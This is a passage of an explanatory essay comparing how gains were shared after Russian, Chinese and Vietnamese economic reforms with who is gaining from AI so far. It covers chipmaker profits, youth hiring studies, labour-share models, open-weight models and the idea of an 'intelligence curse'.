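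Large firms also influenced regional governments to shape the rules for their own benefit, which economists call state capture. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya (2006), in *State Capture*, counted the tax breaks, subsidies, cheap loans and similar favours that regional laws gave to 1,065 large firms between 1992 and 2003. They classed a region as more captured if a few firms received most of the favours. *Laws for Sale*, which uses the same kind of data up to 2000, finds that where capture was high, politically powerful firms did better, unconnected firms did worse and small businesses grew more slowly. It finds no evidence that capture changed total growth, so capture mainly affected who gained. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya's *State Capture and Controlling Owners of Firms* reports that other firms suffered most when the favours went to groups operating in several regions.

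A national law restricted tax breaks for individual firms at the end of 1999, when these breaks made up about a third of all favours. Regional governments gave out more subsidies, loans and cheap energy instead, and the number and concentration of favours barely changed.

President Vladimir Putin, who took office in 2000, attacked the best-known oligarchs. Khodorkovsky went to prison, and Berezovsky and Gusinsky left the country. Their wealth had helped them influence a weak state, but it gave them little protection from a stronger one. Regional capture did not fall, but federally owned firms became the most favoured, and the owners who had won companies through loans for shares lost influence. The change did not spread income either, since the richest 1 percent received a larger share a decade later than in 1996.

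Firms continued to buy favours in the regions. Mironov and Zhuravskaya (2012), in *Corruption in Procurement and Shadow Campaign Financing*, found that firms secretly moved money out of their accounts to pay for regional election campaigns and received public contracts in return. To test whether the payments led to the contracts, they used differences in tax inspectors' quality, which affect how easily a firm can hide money but should not otherwise affect who wins a contract.

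### Shared incomes under one-party rule

The ruling parties in China and Vietnam divided the land but kept their monopoly on power. Fulbright University Vietnam's *The puzzles of political reform in Vietnam* describes how millions of lives have improved while a single party controls the legislature, government, courts and media.

The two parties make decisions differently, though, and this may have affected later inequality. *Institutions and Inequality in Single-Party Regimes* (Malesky, Abrami and Zheng, 2011) starts from the gap between Vietnam's Gini coefficient in 2004, which was 0.37, and China's, which was 0.47. Many economists would have expected the reverse, because Vietnam was more open to trade and had a larger farming population.

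One proposed condition is who has to agree before policy changes. In Vietnam, major economic decisions went to the party's Central Committee, which had 160 members, about 42 percent of them from the provinces. In China, a Politburo of about 25 members made these decisions. Vietnam's 2006 party congress rejected 23 percent of the candidates for full seats on the Central Committee, compared with 8 percent at China's next congress. In 2001, Vietnam's Central Committee had refused to keep the party leader whom the Vietnamese Politburo recommended. A Vietnamese leader therefore needed the votes of many provincial officials, who wanted money for their provinces.

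Between 2001 and 2006, Vietnam spent an average of 5.7 percent of GDP a year on transfers that favoured poorer provinces, and China spent 1.7 percent. Public investment in Vietnam also rose in the two years before a party congress, when leaders needed votes, but China showed no such pattern.

The transfers are weaker evidence that broader participation led to redistribution than they first appear. Before transfers, the poorest 60 percent of provinces raised 13 percent of local revenue in Vietnam and 35 percent in China. After transfers, they accounted for about 45 percent of public spending in Vietnam and 48 percent in China. Vietnam had to move more money because its revenue came from fewer places, and its poorer provinces did not end up with a larger share of spending than China's. The comparison also covers only two countries. China expanded rural pensions and health insurance after 2000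 without opening up its party elections, so broader participation was not the only route to redistribution.

Vietnam may soon provide a better test. *Vietnam in 2025* (Malesky 2026) describes an unusual concentration of political authority there, which allowed leaders to merge provinces, rotate officials and push through other reforms before the 2026 party congress. If broad coalitions kept the transfers large, the transfers should shrink as those coalitions narrow. Testing this will require several years of budgets.

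### Did rulers share the gains because they needed farmers?

Rulers may share more of the gains when they depend on people's work, so they may share less if AI reduces that dependence. In China and Vietnam, the state needed grain for its cities and could not make collective farmers work harder. Both governments relaxed the rules when food was short, but kept the quotas that supplied the cities. China's treatment of farmers after the shortage eased fits this explanation. The government abolished the premium for extra grain after the record harvest of 1984, and state investment in farming had already fallen.

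The next two decades fit less well, because China abolished its agricultural tax and began paying rural pensions in the 2000s, when crops were a much smaller part of the economy and the state needed farmers' output less. The government may have feared unrest, since villagers were protesting against land seizures, or it may have finally had enough money.

Scholars of Vietnam disagree about how much farmers forced reform. The political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet argues in *The Power of Everyday Politics* that peasants transformed national policy. Two writers discussed in *Vietnam in the Reform Era* put more weight on the rulers. Tuong Vu argues that the leaders' loyalty to Marxism-Leninism made them fear reform, and Martin Gainsborough argues that patronage networks shaped its politics more than policies did. Both see reform as a desperate attempt to save the regime. Kerkvliet could still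 be right, because the crisis that frightened the regime came partly from farmers who put little effort into collective fields.

That overlap makes output and consent hard to separate, since a farmer who resists by working less reduces both. Records from within each country could help. If rulers mainly needed grain, they should have given better prices and lower quotas to provinces with large surpluses, and made concessions after bad harvests. If they mainly feared unrest, they should have made concessions after protests, even in provinces with little surplus grain. Minutes of party meetings would be more direct evidence, though leaders may not have stated their motives there either.

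The Russian and Indian cases suggest that a group's ability to obstruct the government mattered more than its size. Russian managers could have stopped privatization in their factories, and they and their workers received majority stakes, while ordinary citizens received vouchers. Indian voters could remove a government, and often did, but the middle 40 percent of adults gained least from the growth that followed the reforms. Chinese and Vietnamese farmers had no competitive elections, but they could withhold the effort that the harvest depended on, and the state had found no way to compel it.

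## Who is receiving the gains from AI so far?

The clearest gain from AI by late 2026 is the profit of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI models run on. Workers and consumers also gain and lose, but their share is harder to measure, and in some cases economists can only infer it. Much of the money now moving through the industry pays for data centres that companies expect to be useful later, and is not yet a productivity gain.

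### Chipmakers and their shareholders

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Out of every $100 in sales, about $25 covered the cost of the products, $8 covered operating expenses such as research, $11 went to taxes and other items, and $56 was net profit. Net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion. Nvidia earned more in that quarter and the previous one, when it made $59.7 billion, than the $120.1 billion it earned in its entire previous fiscal year.

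Shareholders hold the residual claim on this profit. Nvidia paid them $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks during the quarter. Someone with 100 shares had a claim on about $270 of the quarter's profit, but will receive a dividend of only $25 in December. The rest can reach that person through a higher share price, because buybacks give each remaining share a larger claim on future profits. As with farmland, much of the gain goes to whoever owned the asset when its expected surplus rose.

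Nvidia is publicly traded, so its owners include people with ordinary pensions. But shareholders gain in proportion to what they hold, and almost everywhere share ownership is much more unequal than wages. Nvidia's accounts show what shareholders receive as a group, but the split between rich and poor households has to be inferred from surveys and tax records. These sources cover the richest households poorly, which is also a problem for the estimates for Russia and India.

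### Cloud companies and model developers

The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI cloud providers, industrial firms and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter, so other manufacturers will receive part of its future revenue.

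The buyers still have to recover the cost of the chips. If the chips last five years, the buyers of that quarter's products must earn about $22 billion a year from them to get their money back, before paying for electricity, buildings or staff. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, the buyers must earn about $36 billion a year.

Model developers also pay to train a model before they know what it will be worth, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. A developer's sales can grow quickly while it captures none of the gains. For example, a developer that collects $100 in subscriptions and spends $120 on computing and staff has passed on all of its revenue, plus $20 from its investors.

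Cloud companies are in a stronger position because they can reserve scarce chips for themselves, offer developers computing credits and build their own models into software that customers already use. A cloud company may be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor at the same time. Marciniak adds that cheaper computing, smaller models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier for new firms to enter the market, though these firms still need advanced chips and usually someone else's cloud.

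### Construction and productivity

A new data centre adds to national output in the year a company builds it, except for the value of imported equipment, even if it then stands idle. The productivity gain comes later, if people use the centre to produce more. Insee (2026), France's national statistics office, separates these two effects. Nvidia's profit belongs mostly to the first, so it is a better measure of what buyers expect from AI than of what AI has produced. By contrast, the gains that Chinese families divided in 1984 were grain they had already harvested.

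Investors can lose money on a technology that later benefits nearly everyone. Marciniak compares the data-centre boom with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Investment by listed US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Many shareholders lost money and companies such as WorldCom failed, but users benefited because the fibre those companies had laid became part of the later internet.

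The comparison is imperfect. AI chips lose value much faster than fibre, so a crash would leave less behind. But profitable companies with large cash flows are paying for much of the construction, while many telecommunications firms had borrowed heavily. Insee reports that the International Monetary Fund considers a bubble less likely than in the dot-com years, though a sharp correction would hit the US economy hard.

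### Firms that use AI

Between late February and early April 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 French firms. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, ranging from 64 percent in the smallest size group to 83 percent of firms with 1,000 employees or more. Of the firms that used it, 31 percent had already seen productivity gains, which is about one in five of all the firms.

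These are the firms' own judgements, and the survey leaves out shops and wholesalers. Genre and Parpais found that firms expected larger gains within three years, a moderate loss of jobs and no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, customers will get little of the gain. But competition can push prices down whatever firms expect, as it did for Chinese grain farmers in the early 1990s.

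Experiments on single tasks find much larger gains, even with models far weaker than today's. Marciniak cites a trial of 453 professionals, who finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant. The less experienced agents improved most.

Neither study could establish who would keep the gain. Suppose 115 support agents each resolve 20 issues a day, and AI raises this to 23. If customers still bring 2,300 issues a day, the employer needs only 100 agents and can save 13 percent of its wage bill. It could instead keep all 115 on shorter hours for the same pay, or cut its prices to attract more customers. Productivity rises by the same amount in each case, but the gain is divided differently among the agents, the owners and the customers.

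Faster work on one task may also add little to what a firm sells. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased the code programmers wrote by much more than the software they released. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and find customers. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time it takes to release a product, doubling the speed of writing shortens the total time by only 15 percent.

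Where firms do gain, the larger ones seem to gain most. Babina and colleagues, cited by Marciniak, found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly if they were already large. The direction of cause is uncertain, because growing firms may have had more money to invest. An experiment in Kenya avoids that problem. Dang (2026) reports in *Judicious Use of AI Can Help Vietnam Become a High-income Country* that an AI assistant raised the profits of the best-performing entrepreneurs by over 15 percent, while the weakest did about 10 percent worse. Support agents showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because running a business requires more judgement about which advice to follow.

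### Young workers in the United States, France and Canada

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from US payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

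Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 percent. Out of 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, 89 remained, whereas 110 would have had jobs if exposed occupations had kept pace. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 percent

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, since employers did not push out more of those they already had. Base pay did not diverge in the same way, so the salaries of people who kept their jobs apparently neither fell nor rose much because of the change. The people who arrived late lost out, as they did in Chinese villages that had stopped redividing their land.

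Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing about an earlier version of the study, argue that attributing it to AI is a mistake. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Education matters even more. In one set of estimates, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points and was barely distinguishable from zero.

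That result is hard to interpret, because AI may do best at the knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education would remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Using records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, they found that young people lost jobs in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but not in occupations where AI mostly assists them. They do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Their sample also contains more large firms and exposed occupations than the US economy does, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

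*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Fewer contracts have also ended, and firms that use AI intensively have about as many employees as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

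Statistics Canada found little effect, as CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports. The agency used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. Young people's hiring rate fell by more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in the jobs that AI could most easily replace:

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of young workers | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
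| What the researchers measured | Employment | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Jobs more exposed to AI | Down 11% | Fell more | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Jobs less exposed to AI | Up 10% | Fell less | From 4.0% to 3.3% |
| Broad loss of jobs | None | None | None |

The Canadian age range includes teenagers with summer jobs, which could hide a problem among new graduates. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also pointed to tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. However, the Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

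Together, the three studies make it likely that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring in the United States and France, though the size of the reduction is still uncertain. They rule out mass job losses up to mid-2026. This is consistent with older Danish research cited by Dang, which used administrative records and found no effect on earnings or hours two years after chatbots arrived, even though most exposed workplaces had adopted them.

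Freelancers have less protection than employees because a client can stop ordering. Marciniak cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou in which freelancers in work exposed to text and image generators lost jobs and earnings after the tools came out, even if they had strong records. Their clients presumably gained by getting the same text or picture for less.

### The labour share

In 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell below half of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The decline began long before AI, so AI cannot explain most of it. Earlier automation probably contributed. Dang cites an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups of US workers since 1980.

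Employees' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 110 while employees' share falls from 51 to 49.5 percent, their pay still rises from 51 to about 54.5. The construction boom also lowers their share, because Nvidia's profits add to national income without adding much to wages, and it would do so even if no employer had replaced a worker with AI.

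Insee reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while value added has risen. Value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of its purchased inputs. Fewer people are producing more value, so productivity has risen. But value added includes both wages and profits, so these figures do not show how the gain was split between the remaining programmers and their employers. Part of the fall in jobs may also be a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic.

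### What consumers gain and pay

Within two years of ChatGPT's launch, about one in ten of the world's adults was using it every week, according to Dang. Many of them paid nothing, so national income statistics record almost none of what they gained. Economists have to infer those gains from what people would pay. Someone who would pay $20 a month for a service she gets for free gains $240 a year, and 100 million people like her would gain $24 billion a year. These estimates are fragile, because people find it hard to say what they would pay for something they have never had to buy.

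Heavy use of AI is poor evidence that users benefit. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems than those without access, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to tutor students rather than just give answers removed the harm.

Falling prices and open-weight models pass gains on more reliably, since a user who can switch to a free model will not pay much more for a slightly better one. But users still need chips to run open-weight models, much like the farmer in the earlier example who owned a field but had to hire the only tractor. Nvidia gains from cheaper models if they lead people to use more computing. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models.

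Households that never use AI may pay for it through their electricity bills. Marciniak reports a study for the state of Virginia, where demand for power could double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. The study estimated that new power plants and lines, along with higher energy prices, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs. It also found that data centres were paying their full share under current rates, so the increase would come later and depend on how regulators set prices. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the local grid's capacity, some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

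### Countries that use AI but do not own it

Few countries receive the income from producing AI. Dang cites United Nations figures showing that 100 companies, most of them American or Chinese, account for 40 percent of the world's corporate spending on AI research. Only 32 countries have specialized AI data centres, and American and Chinese firms operate over 90 percent of those centres' capacity.

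By early 2026, 26.5 percent of Vietnam's working-age people were using AI tools, a share that had grown faster than in any other low- or middle-income country. The party leader has likened the government's technology programme, Resolution 57, to the 1988 reform that gave families their own fields. But hardware brings in 87 percent of the Vietnamese digital industry's $152 billion in revenue, and foreign-owned firms assemble most of that hardware for export. Their Vietnamese workers earn wages, while the profits belong to owners abroad. Vietnamese users also get less for their money, because the leading models work measurably worse in Vietnamese than in English at the same price.

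## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

Vietnamese farmers gained from the 1988 reform because they knew their fields better than the cooperative's managers did, the harvest depended on their work, each family could farm a plot alone, and the state needed the rice. AI could remove most of these conditions by passing workers' knowledge to the owner of the business, doing the work itself, and giving the state revenue that does not depend on workers. But access to AI is easier to share than land, because a developer can copy one model for millions of people, while a village could give each field to only one family.

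### When the owner learns what the worker knows

A Chinese team leader could not easily tell how carefully a neighbour had weeded, or which field needed draining first. Household farming worked partly because the person who knew these things also kept the harvest. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine what happens to ownership when AI can move this knowledge to a head office.

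Their model has a head office and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each decides how much effort to put in, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so people put in more when they expect a larger share of the result. Their share depends on bargaining, and a manager who owns her café can bargain for more because she could run it without the chain.

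Two quantities matter. The gain from coordination, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when one owner directs both cafés. What a manager achieves alone, α, is a share of what the same effort would produce in her café with the head office's help. Central ownership produces more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.1 and λ is 1.4, the right-hand side is 1.3, which is less than λ, so the head office should own both cafés. The 3 is the ratio of two bargaining weights, one-half on what a manager could produce alone and one-sixth on what she could produce with the head office. Owning her café adds 3 × 0.1, or 0.3, to her reward for extra effort, while joining a coordinated chain adds 0.4. She has more reason to work hard as an employee, and the head office has more reason to invest too. If she could achieve 30 percent of the result alone, the threshold would be 1.9. Central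 ownership might still be better in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the head office's contribution may matter more than the managers'.

This assumes that the owner of the café also gets the knowledge needed to run it. If that knowledge stays in the manager's head, the head office gains nothing by owning the ovens, since it cannot use them without her, and total output is higher when managers own their cafés. Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945, and it describes a Chinese village in 1980 fairly well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes this because companies can now record what used to be personal know-how, for example from sales data and from transcripts of experienced employees at work. Walmart can now find in its checkout data that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant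 executive.

The head office also has to keep track of everything it owns. In a version of the model with *n* identical managers, of whom the head office can follow only *k*, the condition becomes

λ > (*n*/*k*) · (1 + α(*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1))

For a production team of 25 households with α at 0.1, central ownership would do better only if λ exceeded 2.8 when the leader could follow 10 plots, or 1.1 when she could follow all 25. AI raises *k*, the number of plots one person can follow, because a model can read reports from every plot at once. With λ at 1.4, central ownership does better when the owner can follow 20 of the 25.

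These results concern total output, and the manager can lose even when it rises. Suppose a café earns 100 a year when the manager and the chain cooperate, and they split equally whatever cooperation adds to what they could earn apart:

| Who has what | Manager alone could earn | Chain alone could earn | Manager receives | Chain receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager has the café and the knowledge | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
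| Chain has the café, manager has the knowledge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Chain has the café and the recorded knowledge | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

After the reform, a Chinese household was in the position shown in the first row. If the chain could always earn 60 percent of the total without the manager, central control would have to raise the café's income to 350 before she earned as much as she had as an owner. The chain could instead pay her to give up the café, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the parties agree on ownership in advance. But an employee has little left to sell once the company has recorded her knowledge.

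Retailers began to centralize decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its head office to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. This fits the model, but chains may also have grown because they bought goods more cheaply. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

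### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work against centralization. People are still better at some physical tasks, at reading faces and at handling rare cases that leave little data, which is why a radiologist's experience of unusual scans is valuable. Even if AI made every decision, some would have to be made locally. A drone in combat, for example, cannot wait for a distant controller. Laws on mergers, data and human oversight can prevent centralization even where it would be efficient, and many people may want a human judge however capable machines become. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves.

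AI can also spread knowledge from the centre to individuals. A farmer who can ask a model what only an agronomist used to know depends less on the cooperative that employs the agronomist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can make local ownership practical where it was not before, though they think central ownership still has the advantage where coordination matters a great deal.

Frey objects to centralization for a different reason: it stifles innovation. The Soviet Union built a centrally controlled electronics city, Zelenograd, and fell behind Silicon Valley, where many small firms tried different approaches. Japan's carmakers coordinated closely, and by 1980 their workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. But about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went into improving production processes, and the country's growth stalled when the most important inventions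 moved to software. In the United States, antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened markets to the new firms that built the internet economy.

The Japanese case supports both sides, because coordination first raised productivity and then seems to have slowed the search for new products. Countries differ in too many ways for these comparisons to be conclusive, and a company that centralizes its own decisions still has competitors, unlike a Soviet ministry. But Frey's argument and the café model are compatible. Central control could raise output from known methods for years while reducing the number of new ones. The owners could still keep more than before if their share of the gains grew enough to make up for the smaller total.

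Other writers doubt that AI can make central planning workable. Xu (2018), in *Understanding AI from Historical Lessons*, argued that planners can only follow what others have invented, and warned that governments and monopolies might use data to replace markets anyway. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), add that even AGI would not guarantee a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, a head office that runs on AI will still have to rely on employees for knowledge it lacks.

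### What more machines do to wages

Household farming made an extra day of work worth more to the person who did it, and later growth in China spread through wages because factories needed people. Whether AI does the same depends largely on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads employers to use 2 percent more machines per worker.

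Suppose an economy produces

Y = [0.4√K + 0.6√L]²

where K is machines and L is workers. This formula has an elasticity of 2. The workers' share of output is

0.6√L / (0.4√K + 0.6√L)

With one unit of each, output is 1, the labour share is 60 percent and the wage is 0.6. If K rises to 10 while L stays at 1, the bracket becomes 0.4 × 3.16 + 0.6, or about 1.86. Output rises to 3.48 and the labour share falls to 0.6/1.86, or 32 percent. The wage is 32 percent of 3.48, about 1.12. Workers' earnings nearly double, and the machine owners' income rises nearly sixfold.

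The outcome changes when machines are poorer substitutes for people:

| | K = 1 | K = 10, elasticity 2 | K = 10, elasticity 1 | K = 10, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 3.48 | 2.51 | 1.56 |
| Wage | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Owners' income | 0.40 | 2.36 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Labour share | 60% | 32% | 60% | 94% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the economy has plenty of machines but too few people to work with them, so workers receive 94 percent of output. Their wage is higher than at an elasticity of 2, although the economy produces less than half as much. A country could therefore grow faster with AI that replaces workers than with AI that complements them, and still leave its workers worse off.

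A Chinese farming family would have cared less about this split because it kept the returns from both its land and its labour, whereas most employees own little of the equipment they work with. The example also treats all workers as identical, so it leaves out those whose particular skill loses its value while the average wage rises.

### If machines can do everything

At full automation, an employer can use a machine in place of a person for any job. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the change by comparing three periods. Before industry, output depended on land and labour. Land was scarce and populations grew until most people earned only enough to survive. In the industrial age people could build more capital but not more workers, so labour became scarce. Output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold, and wages have risen with it.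 With AGI and capable robots, output becomes

Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where A is the level of technology and M is the machines that can do anything a worker can. Companies can build more of them, so labour is no longer scarce.

The earlier formula, with L + M in place of L, shows what could follow for one unit of human workers:

| | Output | Wage | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, M = 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% |
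| K = 1, M = 9 | 5.28 | 0.44 | 8% |
| K = 10, M = 9 | 10.00 | 0.60 | 6% |

If only the stock of machines that replace people grows, the wage falls by about a quarter even though output is five times higher. If other equipment grows too, the wage recovers to 0.6, so workers gain nothing from a tenfold rise in output. Better technology would help them, since doubling A would double the wage in any row. But no employer would pay a person more than the price of a machine that does the same job, so cheaper machines would push wages down again.

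*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites the economist Matthew Barnett's point that competition with machines, which do not need to eat, could push wages below what a person needs to live on. It also reproduces a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as automation nears completion. In another version, some tasks resist automation, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Whether such tasks exist may therefore matter more to workers than how quickly AI takes over the rest.

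*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls it "highly plausible" that full automation would make workers poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI, though its effect on unemployment is uncertain. If software improves faster than robots, manual workers might gain for a while. A builder could then do better than an accountant for some years, reversing the advantage that schooling gave Indian workers after 1991.

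According to Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, earlier machines mostly replaced physical work, so people could move to jobs that required more thinking, but AI may leave them no such jobs to move to. He also fears that people will stop learning. A student who hears that a model outperforms 85 percent of competitive programmers has less reason to learn to code, so the next group of programmers will be weaker and easier to replace. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case. In the Chinese reform, by contrast, investment rose because families that kept their surplus spent it on houses, fertilizer and equipment.

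Evidence up to mid-2026 fits partial replacement, since employers in the United States and France have hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, but there have been no mass job losses. Drago and Laine predicted that companies would cut entry-level hiring first, because that avoids the trouble of firing people. They expect companies to lay off more senior staff later, which hasn't happened on a large scale.

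### Copies, chips and open-weight models

Training a leading model requires an enormous amount of compute. But unlike a collective farm's tractor, a trained model can be copied, so many people can use it separately as long as they can pay to run it.

Korinek's figures show why few companies can train the leading models. The compute used to train them has doubled every six months, or 16-fold in two years. Chips become only about twice as efficient in that time, so developers have to spend eight times as much. But better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If a leading model costs $100 million to train, the leading model two years later costs $800 million, while a model that matches the old one costs about $8 million, because algorithms have cut the compute by a factor of 6.25 and better chips have halved its price. Followers can therefore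 afford to match older models even as the leading ones become too expensive for them to train. This assumes that these trends continue and that followers learn the better methods.

The value of access depends on how far the affordable models are behind the best ones. Suppose AI saves a company $1 million a year. If only one developer sells a capable model, and the company has already dismissed the people who used to do the work, the developer can charge nearly the whole million. Carvalho calls this the hold-up problem, as economists do, and expects it to happen if a few developers lead the market. Now suppose an open-weight model saves $900,000 and costs $150,000 to run. The company could switch and keep $750,000, so the developer can charge at most $250,000 for the better model. This competition limits what developers capture, but customers and workers gain only if the company has to share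 its savings with them.

Copying also changes what ownership is worth. A field brought in an income because nobody else could farm it, but owning a copy of a model that everyone can download earns nothing by itself. People gain instead through cheaper services or by using the model in their own work. The income goes to whoever owns something others cannot copy, such as chips, electricity supply or a large customer base.

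Carvalho considers a case in which advanced AI is cheap enough for small organizations to run. He points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported training a model comparable to the leading American ones for $5.58 million. If that continued, leading companies could no longer threaten to cut off customers or countries. But he gives several reasons why a few companies might still dominate. Running the most demanding applications may take a lot of compute even if training does not, and governments may restrict powerful models for security reasons, which would protect the companies that already have them. Profits may also move to the companies that build popular services on top of the models, just as Google and Facebook earned more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment.

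Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, treats where the gains from automation will go as a hard question that depends on how buyers and sellers respond to prices in several markets. Cheap access is the most hopeful part of the comparison with land reform, but it resembles the Russian vouchers if users still depend on someone else's data centre.

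### Rulers who do not need workers

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the position of those in charge by voting or rebelling. In simplified form, a self-interested government will spend *c* on its citizens if

*t* · ΔY + *P* > *c*

where ΔY is the extra income that the spending produces, *t* is the tax rate and *P* is what the citizens' political support is worth to the government. If a school place costs $1,000 and raises a child's later earnings by $4,000, a 30 percent tax returns $1,200, and the government profits even if *P* is zero. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises earnings by only $1,000, the tax returns $300. The government will then pay for the school only if support is worth at least $700 to it.

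Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have poorer citizens and worse governments than other countries. Wiens (2013) models bargaining between a state and its citizens and finds two causes of the resource curse. Resource revenue reduces the government's need to tax people, and it makes citizens' threats to withdraw support less credible. Either is enough to cause the curse. In the formula above, these causes reduce the two terms on the left.

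Oil states have turned out very differently, though. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had long-serving autocrats and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its sovereign wealth fund.

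Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from the intelligence curse. Rulers who give in to threats can return to repression later, and AI may help them detect opponents early or fight them with drones. Carvalho makes a similar argument. In his account, European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power to prevent unrest, which also disrupted production. Machines that replace workers would take away their power to disrupt production, and surveillance would make unrest easier to suppress. He cites research finding that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduce later unrest.

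China's history supports the argument only in part, because the government introduced rural pensions when it needed farmers' grain much less. But those pensions are tiny compared with what retired civil servants receive. A state that no longer depends on a group may still support it, though much less generously than people closer to power.

### Why welfare states support people who do not work

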